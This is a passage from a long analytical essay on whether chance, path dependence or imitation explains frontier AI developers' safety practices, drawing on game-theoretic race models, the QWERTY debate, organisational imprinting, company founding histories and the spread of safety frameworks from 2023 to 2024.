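Suppose four companies all test their models before release, each independently skips the tests in a given period with probability 0.1, and the norm collapses if at least two skip them in the same period. The probability that no company skips is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the probability that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. That leaves a 5.2% chance that two or more skip. Over ten periods, the chance that the norm collapses is 42%. If there were 400 companies and 200 had to skip in the same period, about 40 would skip in a typical period, and the chance of reaching 200 would be around 1 in 10⁹⁰. An industry of that size would keep its norm, good or bad, for as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

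Deviations can also overlap even if they start at different times. If each deviation lasts two periods instead of one, the chance that at least two of the four companies are deviating in a given period rises from 5% to 17%.

Accidents can restore a norm as well as destroy it, but one may be more likely than the other. Suppose the four companies return to testing only if at least three of them start again in the same period. The chance of that is 0.37% per period, so in the long run the industry would spend about 93% of its time without the norm. If companies deviated with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the norm would be lost and restored much less often, but the industry would spend 99% of its time without it.

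The main result of the 1993 models is that, as deviations become very rare, the group spends almost all its time under the norm that takes more deviations to dislodge, even if everyone is worse off under it. In an example from Bergin and Lipman, each player gets a payoff of 8 under one norm and 6 under the other. The lower-payoff norm prevails in the long run because it becomes a player's best choice once more than 40% of the other players follow it, while the higher-payoff norm needs more than 60%.

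The prediction depends on players deviating equally often under both norms. Bergin and Lipman argue that this is hard to justify, because people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. If each of the four companies departs from the testing norm with probability 0.02 and from the careless norm with probability 0.2, the testing norm has a 0.23% chance of collapsing each period and a 2.7% chance of recovering once it has collapsed, so the industry tests its models 92% of the time. Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that small deviation rates can approximate any long-run outcome that is possible without deviations, if the rates may differ from one state to another. A fixed tenfold gap is enough to reverse the prediction at rates as high as 2% and 20%, but in their theory the rates shrink towards zero, and one would have to shrink faster than the other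 to reverse it.

Predicting which norm a group of frontier developers will settle on therefore requires knowing who will deviate and when. Laboratory evidence suggests that deviations follow some pattern. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports that a threshold model correctly predicted whether norms would change in 96% of experimental societies. The people who started the changes tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. If companies are similar, some of what looks like chance across the industry comes from their leaders' temperaments.

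### Finite populations in the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied these methods to AI development. In its model, 100 developers race in pairs. The rules resemble those of the race experiment described earlier, in which reckless players move 1.5 times as fast but risk losing their earnings. The final prize is far larger, at 10,000 units for a race that takes a careful developer 100 rounds. Developers then compare results and tend to copy whoever earned more. Occasionally one tries a different strategy at random, and that strategy's fixation probability determines how often the whole population switches to it.

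In a short race, the prize is large enough that everything else can be ignored. Spread over 100 rounds, it is worth 100 units a round. Two careful developers share it and get 50 each. If no disaster happens, a reckless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds, which is worth 150 a round, and the careful one gets nothing. Two reckless developers get 75 each, again if no disaster happens. Developers are therefore better off if all are careful than if all are reckless once the risk of disaster exceeds one-third, since two-thirds of 75 is 50.

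Careful conduct needs a much higher risk of disaster to spread. In a large population, it is more likely than reckless conduct to take over if it earns more against an equal mix of careful and reckless opponents. A careful developer's earnings against the two types add up to 50, and a reckless developer's add up to 225 times the chance of avoiding disaster. Careful conduct therefore earns more only if the risk of disaster exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if all were careful, but copying the most successful leads them to recklessness. The upper threshold rises to 88% with three developers in each race, 92% with four and 94% with five, because a single reckless competitor is enough to take the prize from the rest. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds for short races in which a disaster also eliminates the careful competitors' earnings. These thresholds do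 not account for harm to people outside the race.

The result depends on how distant the prize is. If it is so distant that income along the way matters more than the prize itself, developers who start carefully and then copy their rival's last move have the advantage over reckless ones once the risk exceeds 25%. This figure assumes that nobody detects unsafe work during the race.

The thresholds describe large populations and are little guide on their own to a handful of companies, but the same formulas can be applied to five. Suppose the risk is 60%, four companies are reckless and one is careful. The careful company's chance of converting the rest depends on how strongly companies respond to earnings. In the main setting of Han and colleagues, a lone careful company that compares itself with a reckless one switches to recklessness 98% of the time, and careful conduct takes over with a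 probability of about 5 in a million. If companies respond one-tenth as strongly, which the researchers also tried, the careful company switches 59% of the time and the probability that careful conduct takes over rises to about 9%. With 100 companies and the same weak response, that probability is below one in a billion.

Small numbers thus leave room for chance only when payoffs influence decisions weakly. This view and the incentives view disagree about how strong that influence is, and the model cannot settle the disagreement because the strength is one of its assumptions. A company might respond strongly to the loss of a large customer and weakly to a rival's slightly longer model card. If so, chance would have more influence over the contents of model cards than over release dates.

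Two later versions of the model let developers enforce safe conduct. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can slow down a reckless rival but lose some speed themselves. If the punishment is harsh enough to bring both to a halt, careful conduct has the advantage whenever the risk exceeds 33%. However, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is low and all the developers would gain from going faster.

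*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by making the commitment optional. Developers can agree in pairs to work safely, and only those who break an agreement face punishment. At low risk, most developers race without committing. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the promise and punish cheats. When punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some developers who break their promise of safety survive. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it lacks the penalties that make commitments work in this model.

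Small groups can also help safety for reasons unrelated to luck. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) divide a population of 100 into groups of up to 20. Each member decides whether to follow an ethical norm that reduces its own payoff, and if too few members follow it, the whole group risks a loss. Cooperation does better when the reduction is small, the perceived risk is high and the groups are small. In a small group, one member's choice is more likely to determine whether the group has enough cooperators. If every other member cooperates with probability one half, a member's choice is decisive 37.5% of the time in a group of four that needs two cooperators, and 17.6% of the time in a group of 20 that needs ten. This effect works through payoffs, so it is compatible with the incentives view. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses that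 need evidence from real cases.

### Where companies differ from the models

In the Moran process, a practice spreads because its carriers reproduce. Companies do not reproduce, so their practices have to spread by copying. If developers rarely copy each other's safety practices, fixation probabilities do not apply to those practices, and only the averaging argument remains. Secrecy also makes copying harder, so a company can imitate a rival's published framework much more easily than the rival's internal rules for approving a training run. These models also keep the number of competitors fixed, whereas Anthropic and xAI both became frontier developers after 2015 and brought practices of their own.

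Companies also plan ahead. In the Moran process, a company adopts a costly practice because the company it copies has it, without working out the cost. A real board would ask about the cost, and if it turned down most practices that looked unprofitable, the effective *r* of such a practice would be far below 0.9 and the practice would rarely spread through the industry by chance. Foresight can also protect norms. A company that knows two defections would end the testing norm has a reason to keep testing when it sees a rival waver. Four chief executives can also discuss a problem directly, which would be impractical for 400. A small industry may therefore repair accidental lapses that would end a norm in the models.

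Chance can still matter when firms plan ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms look far ahead, yet both racing and pacing can be stable. A chance event that changes what these firms expect of each other, such as a misread announcement, could move them from one norm to the other.

The most serious difference may be that a frontier developer contains hundreds or thousands of people, so chance events and individual opinions could average out within the company before they affect the industry. Suppose each person independently favours publishing test results with probability 51%. A committee of five would then vote to publish 52% of the time, and a staff of 5,001 would do so 92% of the time. If companies decided the way the larger group does, each would be predictable even if there were only a few. The σ in the averaging formula would be small, and having four companies instead of 400 would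 make little difference.

One reply is that a few executives usually decide on safety practices, rather than the staff as a whole, so the small-number argument applies again inside each company. If four executives have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the influence over a decision, 55% of a typical individual's deviation remains in the outcome, the same share as with the four companies.

Colleagues' opinions are also far from independent. Gabaix notes that Walmart's growth does not become steadier if it doubles its number of supermarkets, as it would if each shop were a separate business, because whatever affects the whole company also affects the new shops. Employees likewise share a chief executive, and the same managers hired many of them. If the opinions of any two employees had a correlation of only 0.1, the average opinion of 5,000 employees would vary about 32% as much as one person's, compared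 with 1.4% if they were independent. Large organisations therefore average out much of the chance variation between individuals, but little of the variation caused by their leaders or by events that affect all staff at once.

Chance also does not easily explain why some practices last. A norm with a 5% probability of collapse in each period survives for 19 periods on average, so an industry governed by chance alone should keep gaining and losing practices. Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment, which the company dropped after 29 months, fits this pattern, but published safety frameworks do not, because they spread to twelve companies and then into law. An accident may have decided who wrote the first framework and what it contained, but random switching does not explain why the practice became harder to abandon over time.

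## The view that early choices persist

Anthropic could have withdrawn its safety framework a month after publishing it in 2023 and suffered little more than embarrassment. By 2026, withdrawing it would have broken California law. On the view that early choices persist, many safety practices have a similar history. A decision makes some later decisions easier and others harder, so it can stay in force after the people who made it have left and their reasons no longer apply.

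### How a small lead can last

Suppose a company has no policy on publishing test results. For each new model, a manager recalls one earlier decision at random and repeats it. The company starts with two precedents, having published one model's results and kept another's private.

Probability theorists call this process a *Pólya urn*, after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball, representing publishing, and one blue ball, representing keeping results private. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

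The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance that the first four draws are all red is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

A fair coin has only a 1/16 chance of landing heads four times in a row, and those heads have no effect on later tosses. The urn, by contrast, now holds five red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share is 5/6. The next draw raises red's share to 6/7 with probability 5/6 or lowers it to 5/7 with probability 1/6. The average is still 5/6, and later draws don't change it either. From this point, red has a 31/32 chance of ending up in the majority. A run of luck that comes later matters much less. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, four red draws raise red's share only from 50% to 52%.

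In the basic urn, early draws affect later ones but do not lock in one colour. Red's share eventually settles, but every final value between 0 and 100% is equally likely at the start, so the company might keep publishing results for 70% of its models. Lock-in requires a stronger tendency to follow the more common precedent. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the probability that the first four draws are all red rises from 20% to 34%. After four red draws, the fifth is red with probability 96%. In the long run, almost every draw is the same colour.

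### Why lock-in needs increasing returns

The manager in this example follows precedent blindly. The economist W. Brian Arthur asked whether history could still determine the outcome if everyone chose in their own interest. He set out a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and developed it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

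In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts technology A or technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In the figures that Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts from the 1989 article, people at first get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. The technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology's payoff rises as more people adopt it. Here it rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, perhaps because users find and fix faults.

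While the two technologies are nearly level, people follow their own preferences and the lead wanders at random. But if A gets more than 20 adoptions ahead, its extra payoff exceeds 2, and even people who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then chooses A, which increases its lead further. One side or the other reaches this point after 441 adoptions on average. The result is quite different if adoption has no effect on payoffs, or reduces them:

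| Effect of ten adoptions on a technology's payoff | What happens once A leads by more than 20 | A's share after 10,000 adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | People still follow their own preferences | Typically within 0.5 percentage points of 50% |
| Falls by 1 | Everyone chooses B until the lead shrinks | Within about 0.1 points of 50% |
| Rises by 1 | Everyone chooses A from then on | Usually below 5% or above 95% |

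Only with increasing returns does the order of arrival decide the outcome. With diminishing returns, any lead corrects itself.

Payoffs still affect the odds under increasing returns. If people who prefer A valued it 3 units more than B, and people who prefer B valued it only 1 unit more than A, then A would need a lead of more than 10 to win everyone over and B would need a lead of more than 30. A would then take the market in about 74% of reruns.

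Once one technology has won, a modest change in incentives has no effect. With the original payoffs and a lead of 100 for A, a person who prefers B still gets 8 units more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 units for B would attract nobody. Arthur found that lock-in may be stronger when people rationally anticipate what later adopters will choose, because an early lead then attracts people before it has raised any payoff.

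Some safety practices probably have increasing returns within a company. The tenth model report takes less work to produce than the first, because the company already has the templates and staff. Other practices have diminishing returns. A fifth team of outside testers is likely to find fewer new faults than the first, so Arthur's model gives no reason to expect the number of testing teams to depend on how many a company happened to start with.

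### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming. The arms manufacturer Remington took on the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States, and rivals were selling designs without such bars. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a row of ten letters that suffice for over 70% of English words.

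Yet in the 1890s the industry moved towards QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s for Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then reinforced each other. Typists needed machines with the layout they had learned. As more typists learned QWERTY, QWERTY machines became more useful to employers, which gave new typists a reason to learn that layout. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

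David also wrote that the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Puffert recounts that they showed the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert reports an expert estimate of about 10%, and he accepts that retraining would cost more than it saved. But he finds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists on their own keyboards, but presented no evidence that any did so in the decisive years.

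Later research has changed the story of QWERTY's origin. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that typing the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on an early Remington would have used neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Such sequences could jam the machine, so QWERTY was an excellent solution, and Galbraith and Kay conclude that economists should stop using it as the standard example of path dependence.

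That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The new findings weaken the claim that the layout was an accident, but not the claim that it outlived its purpose, because a good reason for the original choice does not explain why the layout survived on machines that cannot jam. Kay himself had earlier read similar evidence the other way in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), where he found that it strongly supported David's and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's course.

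### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the keyboard dispute is about waste. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three claims that people tend to run together:

- *First-degree* path dependence: an early choice lasts but does no harm. A company that numbers its risk levels from 1 to 5 instead of 5 to 1 may do so for decades.
- *Second-degree* path dependence: the choice turns out to be a poor one, but nobody could have known this when making it.
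- *Third-degree* path dependence: a better option is known and worth the cost of changing, or was at the time of the choice, yet people fail to take it.

Some critics of this view accept that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common, but doubt that avoidable mistakes last, because somebody could usually profit by correcting them. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A pays 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains 3. If each person looks only at current payoffs, everyone chooses A, although B would be better for everyone after the first 30 adoptions. An owner of B could prevent this by paying the first 20 adopters to choose it. The payments would start at 6 units, shrink as B improved, and total about 63 units. After that B could compete unaided, and the owner could recover the money by raising the price.

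This remedy works only if someone owns the practice being adopted. Nobody owns the practice of publishing test results, so a developer that paid its rivals to start publishing could not charge them for it later. Developers would have to coordinate in some other way.

Coordination can fail even among organised businesses. British railways used small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War, although Puffert cites research finding that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, nineteenth-century regulations protected their rights, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were replaced. The wagons disappeared once the state nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert thinks this may be a third-degree case, depending on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner.

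Waste matters less in judging how far chance shapes safety practices than it does in economics. A harmless but arbitrary choice, such as the order in which a company numbers its risk levels, can have as low a *p* as a harmful one.

### How companies keep the marks of their founding

*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extended the argument from technologies to organisations. People who have worked together share expectations about what the others will do, so they can coordinate without constant instructions. An organisation's channels and codes for passing on information resemble durable equipment because they are expensive to replace. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are a code of this kind. A company can edit the definitions quickly, but its engineers, lawyers and outside testers then have to relearn what each level requires of them.

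The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made a related argument in 1965, which later researchers called imprinting. He observed that industries kept features of the period in which they arose. For example, industries that predated the factory still relied more on unpaid family workers than newer ones did.

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies looked for such marks in individual firms. From 1994 its researchers studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, most no more than ten years old and all with at least ten employees. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) explains that the researchers asked each founder what organisational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive about the present model. They coded the answers on three points: what would keep employees at the firm (love, work or money), how it would select them (for skills, potential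 or cultural fit), and how it would control their work (through colleagues, professional standards, formal rules or direct supervision).

These answers allow 36 combinations, but many firms fell into one of five. In the "commitment" model, for instance, the firm hires people who fit its culture, relies on colleagues to keep one another in line and expects employees to stay because they feel attached to the firm. In the "autocracy" model, employees work for money and the boss watches over them directly.

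*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) has answers from both the founder and the chief executive for 156 firms. Their models fell into the same category in 94 firms (60%), counting all other combinations as a sixth category. Only about 30% would have matched if the two answers had been unrelated. But by a stricter count, which probably includes moves between combinations within the sixth category, 49% of firms had changed their model.

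Much of the persistence may reflect founders who stayed. Baron and colleagues report that 64% of firms still led by a founder had changed none of the three answers, compared with 24% of firms led by somebody else. But one result suggests that founding choices also have their own effect. The founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This also gives some reason to trust the founders' memories, since founders who had adjusted their recollections to fit the present should have given answers that predicted staffing no better than the chief executives' answers did.

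Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001, and 28 failed. Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failure in any given period, whereas hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on it. Among firms that went public, both changes slowed growth in market value. Baron and colleagues found one likely mechanism in a smaller group of firms, where changing the model increased staff turnover, especially among the longest-serving employees, and turnover then hurt performance.

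These results do not prove that changing models caused the failures. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), firms sometimes tightened control over employees under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. A shortage of money could cause both a change of model and failure. The finding that no firm founded on the commitment model failed rests on only 11 firms. At the average failure rate, all 11 would survive by chance about 11% of the time.

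The study is about employment, but employment and safety overlap at a frontier developer that has recruited researchers by promising caution. If the company drops a safety practice, it also changes the terms on which they joined. The Stanford results suggest that its longest-serving staff would be the most likely to leave.

### OpenAI's nonprofit, charter and staged release

OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form in 2015 so that its researchers would not have to earn a return for investors. They could have chosen an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it, which Musk suggested in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published. In 2017 the founders again discussed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

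OpenAI's original reason for being a nonprofit no longer held once large models cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return, with the nonprofit in control. In 2024 its leaders planned to end that control. That autumn, Interconnects expected them to succeed, arguing that a company can raise the roughly $100 billion it needs only if it looks normal to investors or already belongs to a technology giant.

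OpenAI's 2015 choice to be a nonprofit persisted in a modified form, despite its own leaders' attempt to undo it. Charity law made undoing it harder, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object if a charity gave up its assets or its purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to stop a release.

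The structure's effect on OpenAI's conduct is less certain. The nonprofit's board used its strongest power when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but staff and investors pressured it into reversing the decision.

The charter that OpenAI's leadership published in April 2018 constrains the company less. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI gave only an example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to be agreed case by case, when it could have set a fixed trigger or named an outside referee. OpenAI therefore judges for itself whether a rival qualifies. Reversing the promise would damage its reputation somewhat but would not require anyone's consent. OpenAI had not acted on the promise by the time of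 its 2025 restructuring, although it had several strong competitors.

With GPT-2, OpenAI broke with the custom of publishing research models in full. Its research and policy leaders, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, released a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August. They released the full model in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had called for full publication from the start, and two graduate students built a comparable model in the meantime. This episode alone could easily have ended the practice of staged release.

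In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a paid online service, which let it cut off abusers and charge for every use. As the service gained customers, OpenAI had more revenue to lose by returning to full publication, because anyone with a copy of the model could have sold the same service. OpenAI published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of two smaller language models in August 2025, but kept its leading models available only through the service. Staged release also continued outside OpenAI after GPT-2. Anthropic, whose leaders included Amodei and Clark, restricted access to Mythos in 2026.

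### Founding choices at the other four developers

DeepMind's founders bargained for safety terms when Google bought the company in January 2014, and they reportedly secured an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Facebook was also interested, so they could have sold to a different owner or on different terms. Their bargaining power fell after the sale, because Google then owned the company and paid for its computers, and little of what they negotiated is visible in 2026. Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles, and it has since signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

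Anthropic's founders tried to make their safeguard harder to remove. They chose to form a public benefit corporation rather than an ordinary company or a nonprofit like OpenAI, and in 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and a special class of shares entitles them to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The company's charter sets out these rights, so a chief executive cannot cancel them alone, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's survival therefore depends on the shareholders, including, since the listing of November 2026, investors who had no part in designing it.

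Meta chose early on to publish its models' weights. Its research laboratory had favoured open publication since 2013, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, backed the policy. Meta could have restricted access instead, as it did in February 2023 when it offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights within days, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use as well. Meta could not recall weights once others had copied them, but it could change its policy for later models. Outside developers had built products on Llama, but Meta earned its money from advertising and could disappoint them without losing much revenue. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory.

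xAI's late start was partly Musk's choice, since he founded it only five years after leaving OpenAI. A late entrant might take fewer precautions because it has ground to make up, which would fit xAI's low grade in the AI Safety Index. Timing explains little of this by itself, however. Anthropic, with the best grade, began only two years earlier, while Meta, which also scored poorly, had run an AI laboratory for a decade before xAI existed.

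xAI also began as a public benefit corporation, but had dropped this status by May 2024, with so little resistance that journalists noticed only in the following year. In 2026 SpaceX absorbed the company. OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general to change its founding structure, while Musk could change xAI's almost at will. The strength of a founding choice seems to depend heavily on whether anyone outside the management can enforce it.

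### Did the profitable choices simply survive?

Someone who thinks incentives explain safety practices can accept all these histories and still deny that early choices explain much. Companies may try many practices in their first years, keep those that benefit the business and drop the rest. Historians would then trace the surviving practices back to the founders and overlook the ones that were dropped. On this view, staged release lasted because it became a way to sell access, and Meta's openness ended when it stopped benefiting the business.

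A company's history can affect which choice is most profitable, so profit and history are not always rival explanations. In Arthur's model, everyone chooses the option with the higher payoff, but the order of arrival determines which option that is. Suppose that, for a company, setting up a team to publish test results costs 10, running it costs 2 a year, and managers look five years ahead. Alder already has a team, so it keeps publishing as long as the benefit exceeds 2 a year. Birch has no team and would also have to recover the setup cost, which is 2 a year over five years, so it starts only if the benefit exceeds 4 a year. If the benefit is 3 a year, both firms maximise profit by doing different things, and they continue to differ as long as nothing else changes.

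The objection is therefore right when the benefit is below 2 or above 4, since both firms then do the same thing whatever their past. Between those values, what they do depends on the early choice. One can tell the two situations apart by asking whether a new company with the same customers, investors and legal duties would adopt the practice today. If it would, incentives are enough to explain why the practice survives. If older companies keep a practice that the new company would not adopt, an earlier decision is probably the reason.

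OpenAI's nonprofit control passes this test of persistence, because no major developer founded since has copied it and OpenAI's leaders tried to give it up. Staged release does not pass, because a new company selling access to a powerful model would have commercial and legal reasons to control who uses it. The practice may still have begun by chance, but those reasons are enough to explain why it survived.

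Early choices may also determine current practice at frontier developers only under a narrow range of conditions. Setting up a reporting team is cheap for a company with billions in revenue, and the benefits and costs of a practice can change severalfold within a year. Early choices are more likely to last when reversing them requires someone else's consent, as with a charity's assets, or when so little money is at stake that nobody reconsiders them, as with the format of a model card.

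## The view that companies copy one another

On the view that companies copy one another, developers often adopt a practice because a competitor already has it. This would explain why the same practices appear at companies with quite different pasts, which a company's own past cannot explain. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 eleven other companies had one, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the South Korean search company Naver and the Emirati technology group G42. If so, chance events at the first company to adopt a practice matter more than those at any other company, because the others copy the results.

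### Three routes to similarity

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field become alike through pressure, copying under uncertainty, and shared professional training.

Pressure comes from governments and other organisations that a company depends on. If a minister asks five developers for their safety policies, all five will probably produce one, even if none has read another's.

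Managers are most likely to copy another organisation when they are unsure what works, and they choose one that seems successful or respected. In 2023 nobody knew which precautions would be enough for an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so developers had good reason to look at the precautions others had chosen.

Shared training can make companies alike without copying. People who studied in the same departments, read the same papers and worked for the same employers have similar ideas of good practice, and they take these ideas to each new job.

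Of these routes, only copying under uncertainty is imitation in the sense used here. Shared training is a common cause, as is pressure that falls on several companies at once. Pressure is also an incentive, so a company that yields to it fits the incentives view equally well. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that the routes are hard to separate in practice. They also noted that early adopters of a practice usually want to perform better, whereas later ones may only want to look legitimate. If that holds for AI, later safety frameworks should resemble the early ones in form but have less substance.

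### Copying as a way of learning

Copying can be a sensible response to ignorance. Suppose five companies decide in turn whether to publish a safety framework. Publishing is either worthwhile for all of them or for none, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each company's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier companies decided but not what their research found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a company follows its own research.

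The first company follows its own research. The second does too, because if its finding conflicts with the first company's decision, the two cancel out. Suppose both publish. The third company can infer that both had favourable findings. Even if its own finding is unfavourable, two favourable findings against one leave a 70% chance that publishing is worthwhile, so it publishes whatever it found. The fourth company therefore learns nothing new from the third's decision. It is in the same position as the third and publishes too, as does the fifth.

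Economists call this an *information cascade*. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed it in 1992, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model that year. In the example, all five companies make the same choice 58% of the time, compared with 17% if each relied only on its own research. Their agreement is also less reliable, because only two of them used their own judgement. When all five agree in a cascade, they are right 84% of the time, compared with 99% when they agree independently.

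Cascades are fragile because the public evidence still amounts to two findings, however many companies have followed. One unfavourable public report, as reliable as a single company's research, would make the next company rely on its own research again. Unlike lock-in, a cascade does not grow stronger with each adopter, so a practice that spread only in this way should be easy to drop.

The model leaves out the important fact that the value of a precaution in AI can depend on how many other companies take it. A company that pauses loses ground only if its competitors continue. A competitor's decision therefore changes what a company stands to gain or lose from a precaution, as well as the evidence available to it.

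### The first three frameworks

The idea of a safety framework came from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out five parts of a good policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer should state which abilities would be too dangerous under its current protections, which protections it needs, how it will test for the abilities, whether it will pause if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

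The influence ran largely from METR (then called ARC Evals) to Anthropic, although METR published its framework on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR credited Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, with much of the framework's content and design.

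Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Each level set requirements for securing the stored model and safeguarding its use. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. It also promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet these requirements.

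Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would reward solving safety problems.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated models from Low to Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' work on Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to METR's page rather than Anthropic's. It set limits on development and deployment but described pausing as a "last resort" that might be necessary. OpenAI (2025) restated these limits in a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments.

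Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government in a footnote, and thanked METR for its expertise.

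Four days later, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a joint promise by sixteen companies. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025.

| Policy | How it rates danger | What follows if safeguards are not ready |
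|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | One level for the whole model | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four levels in each of four categories | No deployment above Medium and no further development above High, apart from safety work |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical levels in each of four domains | Put work on hold, or add other protocols |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets | In the extreme, neither develop nor deploy the model |

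At their core, all three companies' policies test how close a model is to a dangerous ability and call for stronger safeguards at each threshold. Some details also match. Anthropic and OpenAI both defined "catastrophic" damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. All three companies timed their tests by *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. This unit spread among the companies, but each chose its own testing interval. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, OpenAI after every twofold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase.

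### The pause spread least

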